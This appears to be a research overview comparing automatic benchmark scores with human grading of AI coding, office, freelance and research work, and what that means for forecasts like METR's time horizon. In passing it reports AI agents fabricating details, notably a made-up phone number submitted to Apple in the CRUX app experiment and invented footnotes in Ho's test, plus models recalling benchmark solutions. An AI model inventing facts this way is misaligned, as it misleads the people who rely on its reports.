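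The reasons also show differences between models that the test scores hide:

| Model | Problems passed, out of 95 | What the maintainers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Fewest accepted patches of the Claude models |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted, but also more passing patches that didn't solve the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more accepted, but many more where code quality was the only fault |
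| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

Opus 4, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had almost equal test scores, but the maintainers saw a clear difference between them. The test scores made GPT-5 look better than it was and barely reflected Sonnet 4.5's real improvement over Opus 4.

The review differed from ordinary practice in two ways that affect acceptance. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models, since all four passing patches in the earlier study had too few tests. But the maintainers also had to review the patches without the automatic checks they normally run, although METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

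### Whether the gap is growing

Acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR considers this weak evidence because the standard error is 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

Even a reliable difference of this kind wouldn't show that code quality is falling behind. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%, acceptance rises from 20% to 30%. Acceptance rises ten points less than the pass rate, even though the passing patches are as good as before.

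The real figures fit this explanation. The pass rate on the 95 problems rose from 32% to 66% in about 15 months, roughly 28 points a year. If the adjusted acceptance rate had stayed at 58% of the pass rate, it would have risen by 16 points a year, 12 points more slowly than the pass rate. METR measured a difference of 9.6 points a year, so the maintainers may well have accepted the same share of passing patches throughout.

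Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects the gap to matter less over time. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall soon disappears. If maintainers keep accepting the same share of passing patches, he is right that acceptance will eventually reach the level of today's test scores. But test scores would still overstate the abilities of the models of that time by the same proportion.

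### One attempt without feedback

The models in METR's study had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human contributors can normally revise a patch after maintainers object to it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. It also warns against treating the results as a fair comparison between AI and people.

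Maintainers accept a much larger share of patches when people are involved in making them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 proposed changes that developers made with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that maintainers eventually merged 83.8% of them. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because the developers chose which tasks to give the agent and which results to submit. They often used it for documentation, tests and tidying up code.

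Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at patches that coding agents had written to make software faster. Maintainers merged 41% of them, compared with 80% of similar human patches. But of 30 merged agent patches whose speed the researchers measured, nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have revealed a lack of improvement.

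In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used a code-analysis program to examine 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged. Many of the fixes had introduced new quality problems, some of them severe, and the researchers concluded that merging is not a reliable sign of quality. Maintainers' decisions are closer to what a software project needs than test results are, but maintainers also accept some flawed code.

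### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of them.

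The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, from the code-checking tool pylint, the task is to produce diagrams that show the types of a program's variables. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A model that solves the problem with a function called `read_types` fails before the tests check its diagrams.

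In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example, a patch to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three. The benchmark's description mentions only one, so a model that fixes only that bug gets no credit.

Even if every problem that OpenAI didn't audit is sound, about 82 problems are flawed, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain had earlier put the share at 5% to 10%. They manually checked 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid.

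Claude Opus 5 scores 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, updated in September 2026. It failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered flawed. If models really couldn't solve those 82, no score could exceed about 84%.

Some of these passes may come from good guesses about a project's conventions, but others probably come from memory. The original fixes are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. On one problem from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling that a later version of Django had introduced it. Scores near 100% are therefore poor evidence that the tests are fair.

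OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Over eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these under the supervision of a researcher, who judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Some of the broken tasks must still be possible to pass, because a model that failed all 200 could score at most 72.6%.

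Some of the flaws can raise the models' scores. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The supervised agents' figure was only 4.1%.

Tests can be too strict or too lenient because the original developer wrote them to check one particular patch, not to define what any good solution must do. They can reject a correct solution because it uses different names from that patch, and they can miss mistakes that the patch's author never made.

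### Why METR found so few false fails

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such patches, covering 27 problems. They found an acceptable patch for only one problem, or 3.7%, which seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 59.4%.

Much of the difference comes from which problems the two organisations looked at. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to have faulty tests. METR used failing patches from its pilot study and a later check, without selecting for difficult problems.

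OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular patch was good enough to merge. A model can write a bad patch for a problem that also has bad tests, and a maintainer can reject a working patch for being too messy. The maintainers accepted only about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, so if one patch in 27 was acceptable, two or three of the 27 could easily have worked.

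The sample of 27 is also small, so the true rate of false fails could be as high as 19%. The models failed the tests on about 42% of the problems. At METR's measured rate of 3.7%, false fails would add less than two points to acceptance, or a little over two after adjustment. At 19%, they would add 8 points, or 12 after adjustment, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 12. False fails could explain part of METR's gap, but probably not all of it.

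### Models from 2026

The newest model in METR's study came out in September 2025, and METR's *Notes*, a list of its smaller studies, doesn't include a repeat of the study with later models. The closest substitutes are two benchmarks from 2026 designed to automate a maintainer's judgement.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed what a patch needs before they would merge it. Programs and model judges apply these criteria. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality.

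One task is to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass. The patch fails the maintainer's criteria because if a developer later changed where the new function sends warnings, the first line of this warning would go to the new place and the rest would not.

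FrontierCode also addresses some of the faults described above. It lets a model adapt the tests to a patch that uses different function names, which would have helped with the pylint problem. It requires the tests an agent writes to fail on the old code, a rule that 17 of the 28 sets of tests in *Merged, Not Measured* would have broken.

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores don't show the gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers, because Lu and colleagues didn't publish a tests-only score for the same tasks. Cognition has since replaced this version on its leaderboard with FrontierCode 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

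Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, reports both scores. Its "basic" score counts patches that pass tests of the program's behaviour, and its "tasteful" score counts those that a panel of two models also judges to be good code. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic score of 62.1% and a tasteful score of 34.7% for Claude Opus 5. The gap of 27 points is close to METR's, but this may be a coincidence, since the tasks and the standard of quality are different.

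Opus 5's basic score is 40% higher than that of Opus 4.8, the previous model, or about 59 tasks out of 95 compared with 42. The tasteful score rose only from 30.5% to 34.7%, or from 29 tasks to 33. So the share of passing patches that were also tasteful fell from about 69% to 56%.

This is some evidence that test scores can improve much faster than code quality, which METR's data couldn't establish. But it comes from one pair of models, run at different effort settings, and no maintainer reviewed the patches. Snorkel AI reports that its panel's judgements agree with those of human experts, though this may not hold for every new model, especially if developers start training models against similar judges.

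## What people find when they grade AI work themselves

The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed every test. If automatic grading also misses weaknesses in other kinds of work, AI systems should do badly when people grade them. They do on some tests, but on others experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's more than half the time, so the choice of grader can't fully explain the results.

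### Office work with full instructions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built its benchmark of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment company who has to prepare a price quote. The prices are in a spreadsheet, and the standards the quote must meet are online.

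An expert grades an AI answer by comparing it with one that a professional in the same occupation gave to the same request, without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For each model, OpenAI collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, a total of 1,980, which is about a year of one person's working time.

When OpenAI released GDPval in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%.

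A loss didn't always mean the work was useless. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged about half of its answers usable but weaker than the professional's. In another 23% of cases, they preferred the model's answer. They judged about 29% of the answers unfit for use, including roughly 3% they called catastrophic, a category for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. A win rate counts a loss caused by such a mistake the same as one caused by a clumsy layout.

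### Easy grading and precise instructions

These results are awkward for the view that AI looks good only where grading is easy. GDPval answers are slow and expensive to grade, and models still overtook the professionals within months. What GDPval shares with maths and coding benchmarks is that its tasks are precisely specified: the instructions and files contain everything needed to work out what to produce. That is different from being easy to grade, and a task can have either property without the other:

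| | Precise instructions | Loose instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to grade** | A maths problem with a numerical answer | Running a shop at a profit |
| **Hard to grade** | A written proof, or a price quote like the one above | Research on an open question |

Kapoor and colleagues describe how Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. A shop's profit is easy to calculate, but nobody had told the model how to make one. It lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit every week, although journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* still talked it into giving everything away.

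Contest problems, by contrast, state exactly what to prove, but the proofs are hard to grade because someone has to follow a prose argument to decide whether it succeeds. Models have done very well on these too. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges gave Google DeepMind's Deep Think system 35 points out of 42, with full marks on five of the six problems. OpenAI announced the same score for its own model, but the graders were former medallists it had recruited. The official grading probably cost little extra, since the judges and marking schemes were already in place for the students. Shao and colleagues' system, which mathematicians also graded, later solved five of the same six problems.

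Patwardhan and colleagues also tested the effect of precise instructions directly. They cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where to find the data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 then did worse in experts' grading, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. People graded the answers to both versions, so easy grading can't explain the difference.

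This experiment covered only one model, and it doesn't show how well a professional would have done with the shorter prompts. A professional might have done worse too, or might have asked the client a question, which GDPval doesn't allow.

Precise instructions may matter partly because they make it easier to build a check. Dash and colleagues could turn users' requests into checklists because the requests contained the criteria, and a developer could do much the same with a GDPval task. Kapoor and colleagues argued earlier that developers can train on whatever is precise enough to benchmark, and this may therefore apply to some human-graded tasks too.

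Brand and Burnham's review compares GDPval with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert about two hours. A model grades the APEX-Agents tasks against a rubric. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below the 74% on GDPval, even though GDPval's tasks are longer and people grade them. One likely reason is that each APEX-Agents task comes with many irrelevant files, some from unrelated projects, and the agent has to find the ones it needs. But the builders also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the irrelevant files may explain only part of the difference.

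### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, makes AI look much worse than GDPval does. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them through the freelance platform Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another wanted a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". The average project took 29 hours and cost about $600.

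Human evaluators judge the AI's work as a client would, because detailed rubrics for each project were often inadequate. In early trials, Mazeika and colleagues found that a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of gap in medical rubrics.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. The record was about 4% in February 2026. By the middle of the year it had risen to 15.8%, or 38 projects, with Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the figure as 16.1%.)

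Some of this rise comes from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The latest agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. But these changes can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the team extended the time limit and installed more software.

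The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount on every project, the 38 acceptable results would have cost about $950 each, more than the freelancers charged on average. A client would also have had to sort the acceptable results from 202 unacceptable ones.

These low scores show that precise instructions aren't enough. The briefs contain all the necessary information, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required contact with other people. Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores partly to the projects' length, but the newest models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They also point to the type of work, since most of the projects involve images, video or sound, which models handle less well than text. Even a complete brief can leave the standard of quality unstated. For example, a client who asks for a photorealistic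 ring expects a jeweller's finish without having to describe one.

### When a model replaces the human graders

The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge for the same projects. The judge is an agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The Center adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier models, then tried it on two new ones:

| Model | Acceptable according to people | Acceptable according to the judge |
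|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The Center tuned the judge to produce the match in the top row, so that match is not evidence that the judge is accurate. On the new models, the judge accepted two to three times as much work as people did. Opus 4.8 scored about 16 points higher than the earlier models when the judge graded the work, but only 5 points higher when people did. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

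One project shows how work can fool a judge like this. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. To discover this, the judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it. Today's agents are bad at operating such programs, so the judge tends to have the same weaknesses as the agents it grades.

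For GDPval, the choice of grader seems to matter less. OpenAI's automatic grader, based on GPT-5, agrees with an expert 66% of the time, while two experts agree with each other 71% of the time. Two graders who picked winners at random would agree about half the time, so the automatic grader's agreement with an expert is about three quarters as far above chance as a second expert's. It agrees with experts less often on work from OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own answers.

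GDPval-AA, the version of the benchmark graded by a model, uses only the public tasks and has a different judge, Gemini 3 Pro. The judge compares the models' answers with each other, not with the professionals', so GDPval-AA can show that one model is better than another but not whether either is as good as a professional.

### An app in Apple's store

CRUX, a project by Kapoor and colleagues, gives agents one long real-world task at a time, and people then read the records of what the agent did. In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The programming was deliberately easy because the researchers wanted to know whether the agent could also handle security certificates, write and publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review.

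The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent checked on the review so often that the total cost rose to about $1,000. Before the run, the researchers had spent about eight hours setting up the agent and its accounts.

The AI made two errors. It couldn't find the login details the researchers had given it, so they had to help. It also gave Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking for a real one. The researchers had told it that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged it to make up the number.

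Apple approved the app despite the false phone number and a broken sound switch. A test that recorded only whether the app reached the store would have missed both faults, even though outside reviewers approved it. The researchers found the invented number only when they went back over the agent's work.

### Two unpublished research questions

The second CRUX experiment tested much more open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question is about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other is about how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect changes in the character of its data. Because the findings weren't public, the agents couldn't look them up.

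Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. The papers' own authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug for them. In a survey before the experiment, 9 of 11 coauthors had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

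The failures were in deciding what to investigate and when to start again. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on one approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and gave them all up within 14 hours, after small tests. It then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

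The agents could get reviews from another agent and from outside tools. The reviewing agent found many of the faults that the human graders later named, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the stricter reviews were discerning or would have rejected any paper.

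In a repeat of the table experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol worked in OpenAI's own agent software. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and again produced nothing that Kirgis and colleagues considered a new contribution. They plan further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

The contrast with the iPhone app fits the idea that specification matters. An older Claude model in a similar set-up came close to publishing the app without help. Apple's forms specified what to provide at each stage, whereas researchers have to work out for themselves which experiment would settle a question.

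But precise instructions didn't guarantee success here either. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, a clear rule that a program could check instantly. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of their instructions over the long runs.

### Three tasks from one person's job

Anson Ho of Epoch AI ran a much cheaper test in February 2026. He gave AI agents three tasks from his own job, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and judged whether he would use the results:

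| Task | Result | When Ho gives AI an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | The site worked, but it gave wrong predictions and lacked some features | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied survey data | After about 40 comments from Ho, he would still have preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
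| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | An agent copied the text to one of them but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The article was the only loosely specified task. Ho supplied the topic and the data but couldn't fully describe what would make the article good. He expects AI to take longest to master this task, partly because companies can't easily measure whether a model's writing has improved.

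Moving the finished article is precisely specified and easy to grade, since a program could compare the two texts. Ho normally spends about two tedious hours on it. One agent clicked on a menu and then reported that nothing had opened, although Ho could see the menu. It later tried to read the article one screenshot at a time. This failure came from poor control of ordinary websites, so neither grading nor specification explains it. Karpathy's point about training attention may apply, since developers had worked on coding for longer than on clicking through web pages.

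Ho's results are also becoming outdated. He tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the article, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has nearly quadrupled since February. He can repeat the test on the dates in his forecasts, but he remains the only grader and always knows that AI did the work.

### How reliable the human grades are

Small samples limit what the tests can show. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 15 projects and Opus 4.8 on 20, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Fable 5's 38 successes are a clearer improvement. Two research papers can show that a well-funded agent sometimes fails at research, but they provide little evidence of how often.

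High agreement between graders can also be weak evidence that they share a standard, because graders who reject almost everything will usually agree. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree 95% of the time. If they each accepted a random 15.8%, which is Fable 5's rate, they would agree only 73% of the time, so 94% agreement on Fable 5's work would be much better evidence of a shared standard.

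Experts disagree about research too. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are less open to such doubts than borderline scores would be, and both graders said they were confident.

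Those graders weren't neutral, however. They had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they have published the reviews so that others can check them. GDPval's blind comparisons weren't completely blind either, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

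Finally, human-graded tests are hard to repeat. Each CRUX task had only one main run, so nobody knows how much the result would vary. Answers can also become available over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks are set in a period that has now passed, such as one that requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened. The paper on personas has also become public, so the answer may be in a future model's training data before anyone tests it.

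## What automatic grading does to estimates of AI progress

To forecast AI progress, researchers need scores for many models, all graded the same way over several years. Human grading rarely produces these because it is slow and hard to repeat, so forecasters rely on automatic scores. If those scores overstate AI's ability by the same factor every year, forecasts based on them will be off by a fixed number of months. If they also overstate how fast ability grows, the error will increase the further ahead the forecast goes.

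### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known series is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. (The model itself may need only a few minutes.) Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the original method:

1. METR collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. The longest take many hours.
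2. Professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
3. Each model attempted each task about eight times.
4. For each model, METR fitted a curve that relates task length to the chance of success.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × d))

Here *d* is the number of doublings between the task's length and the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6, so a model with a one-hour horizon should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, which are two doublings below its horizon, and 23% of four-hour tasks. It should complete 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes.

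The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) revised the tasks in January, and the horizon still doubled every 196 days when the old and new results were combined.

Kwa and colleagues used a program to score every task. They list automatic scoring first among the ways their tasks differ from real work, because it restricts the form a solution can take and leaves little need for value judgements.

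### A wrong level and a wrong rate

Kwa and colleagues show that an error in the doubling time affects a forecast more than an error in the horizon itself. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month (167 hours). At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If each doubling took twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

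The same arithmetic applies to work that a program can't grade. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for some kinds of task than for software. If both horizons double every four months, the shorter one stays 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or 21 to 27 months. But if the shorter one doubles only every eight months, the ratio between them grows eightfold in two years.

Suppose software tasks have a horizon of eight hours today and another kind of work has one of 7.5 minutes, which is 64 times shorter:

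| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, doubling every four months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Other work, doubling every four months | 7.5 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Other work, doubling every eight months | 7.5 minutes | 21 minutes | 1 hour |

In the middle row, the other work reaches today's software horizon in two years, while in the bottom row it takes four. Both rows start from the same score, so testing models once can't show which row matches reality.

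A grading error affects the estimated growth rate only if its relative size changes over time. Measured horizons that double every four months grow 64-fold in two years. If the scores overstate the horizon by a factor of two at the start and four at the end, the true growth is 32-fold, with a doubling time of 4.8 months.

### Reasons to suspect the rate

Such an error would most likely grow through training. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), notes that METR's tasks could all be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. If developers get better each year at training models on such tasks, and the models' gains carry over only partly to other work, the gap between their scores and their ability at other work will widen.

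METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four in 2024, the year OpenAI released o1. Kwa and colleagues think reinforcement learning on outcomes could explain the acceleration. They also warn that the boost could be a one-off, with growth slowing again once developers had used up the easy gains. The timing fits this explanation, but other things also improved in 2024, and the faster trend was estimated from only seven leading models.

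Narrow training could also raise the estimate. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained heavily on such contests could lengthen its model's measured horizon without making it much better at other software work. The long-run trend stayed stable after METR revised its tasks, which is some evidence against a large effect of this kind. But the revised tasks are also scored automatically, so the comparison can't rule out an effect that all checkable tasks share.

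### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tested whether progress was slower on tasks that look more like real work. They scored their longer tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 factors that applied. These factors included whether the environment changes by itself, whether a single mistake can ruin the result, and whether the task comes from real life.

Messier tasks were harder for AI than their length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But AI progressed about equally fast on messier and tidier tasks. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

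This is evidence for a constant lag, though only over a limited range of messiness. The average task scored 3.2 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A program graded the messy tasks too, so the comparison tests whether the kind of task affects the growth rate but can't show what effect a change of grader would have.

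People did grade one small part of the study. METR gave three models six coding tasks from its internal work, and the maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's. One task, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes, and the models never fully completed it in about 30 attempts. Outside contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers on these tasks, and the models did roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict.

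So the level of a time horizon depends heavily on whose time METR measures. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 5 to 18 equals 9 to 17 months of progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new hire or a remote contractor can do in that time, because an experienced employee already knows the project and would get much further. The exercise covered only three models and six tasks, which is too few to show a trend.

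### Computer use and driving

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software:

| Kind of task | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and maths contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
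| Driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |

The computer-use tasks are simple. Epoch AI reports that on OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks in the middle row, people take a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeed about 73% of the time. METR estimates that AI's computer-use abilities trail its software abilities by about two years, which is consistent with the lag calculated above for equal growth rates.

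The estimate is rough because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume that success falls with task length as it does on software tasks. OSWorld's developers also traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A weakness like that could keep the horizon short for years and then disappear quickly once somebody fixes it. A smooth trend would predict neither the long delay nor the sudden improvement.

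OSWorld is also scored automatically. Its results, like the messiness ratings, show that AI can be far worse at one kind of checkable task than another and still improve at a similar rate at both.

AI improved most slowly at driving, the only case in METR's comparison that didn't come from a benchmark. This fits the critics' view, but driving also involves physical danger and requires extreme reliability, so it is weak evidence about legal advice or management. METR acknowledges that it doesn't know whether performance on real work differs from performance on benchmarks by a constant factor or grows at a different rate. It adds that people may choose benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster than it is elsewhere.

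### How much ability a longer horizon represents

Even when the grades are right, the time horizon measures progress unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It estimates how hard each task was for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, then compares this difficulty with the task's length.

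Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A slightly better model could therefore start succeeding across that whole range at once, and its time horizon would jump. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

The paper doesn't dispute the exponential growth. Its plot of each system's estimated ability, without conversion to human time, nearly matched METR's original curve. It raises a concern about longer tasks, where nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily with length. It also assumes that the tasks represent real work, so it doesn't settle how automatic grading affects the estimates.

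Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people can also distort measured growth, independently of any errors in grading. When Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days for their own tasks over a similar period. For the easiest problems, the benchmark's annotators estimated about 4 minutes, while METR's contractors took about 33. Underestimating the times for easy problems lowers the horizons of weak models most, so later models seem to have improved more than they did.

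### Sixty thousand grades from workers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) collected more than 60,000 human grades, a much larger set. They gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, and workers with relevant experience graded the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

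The best models reached that standard on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and on more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's estimate of four months. On its face, this suggests that automatic grading understates progress.

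Mertens and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Success on their tasks hardly depends on length, with a tenfold increase in length lowering the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. A model that gets 6.6 points better at everything can therefore handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Nguyen and Fithian found such a weak effect of length only for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, but Mertens and colleagues found it for tasks ranging from a few minutes to several days.

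When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, success fell four times as steeply with task length as it did in their own data. If their own curve were that steep, the improvement they measured would give a doubling time of about 11 months instead of 2.7.

Another way to compare the two datasets is by the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures:

| | Doubling time | Yearly growth in the odds of success |
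|---|---|---|
| Workers' grades | 2.7 months | About 1.4 times |
| METR's automatic scores, at the faster recent rate | 4 months | About 2.7 times |

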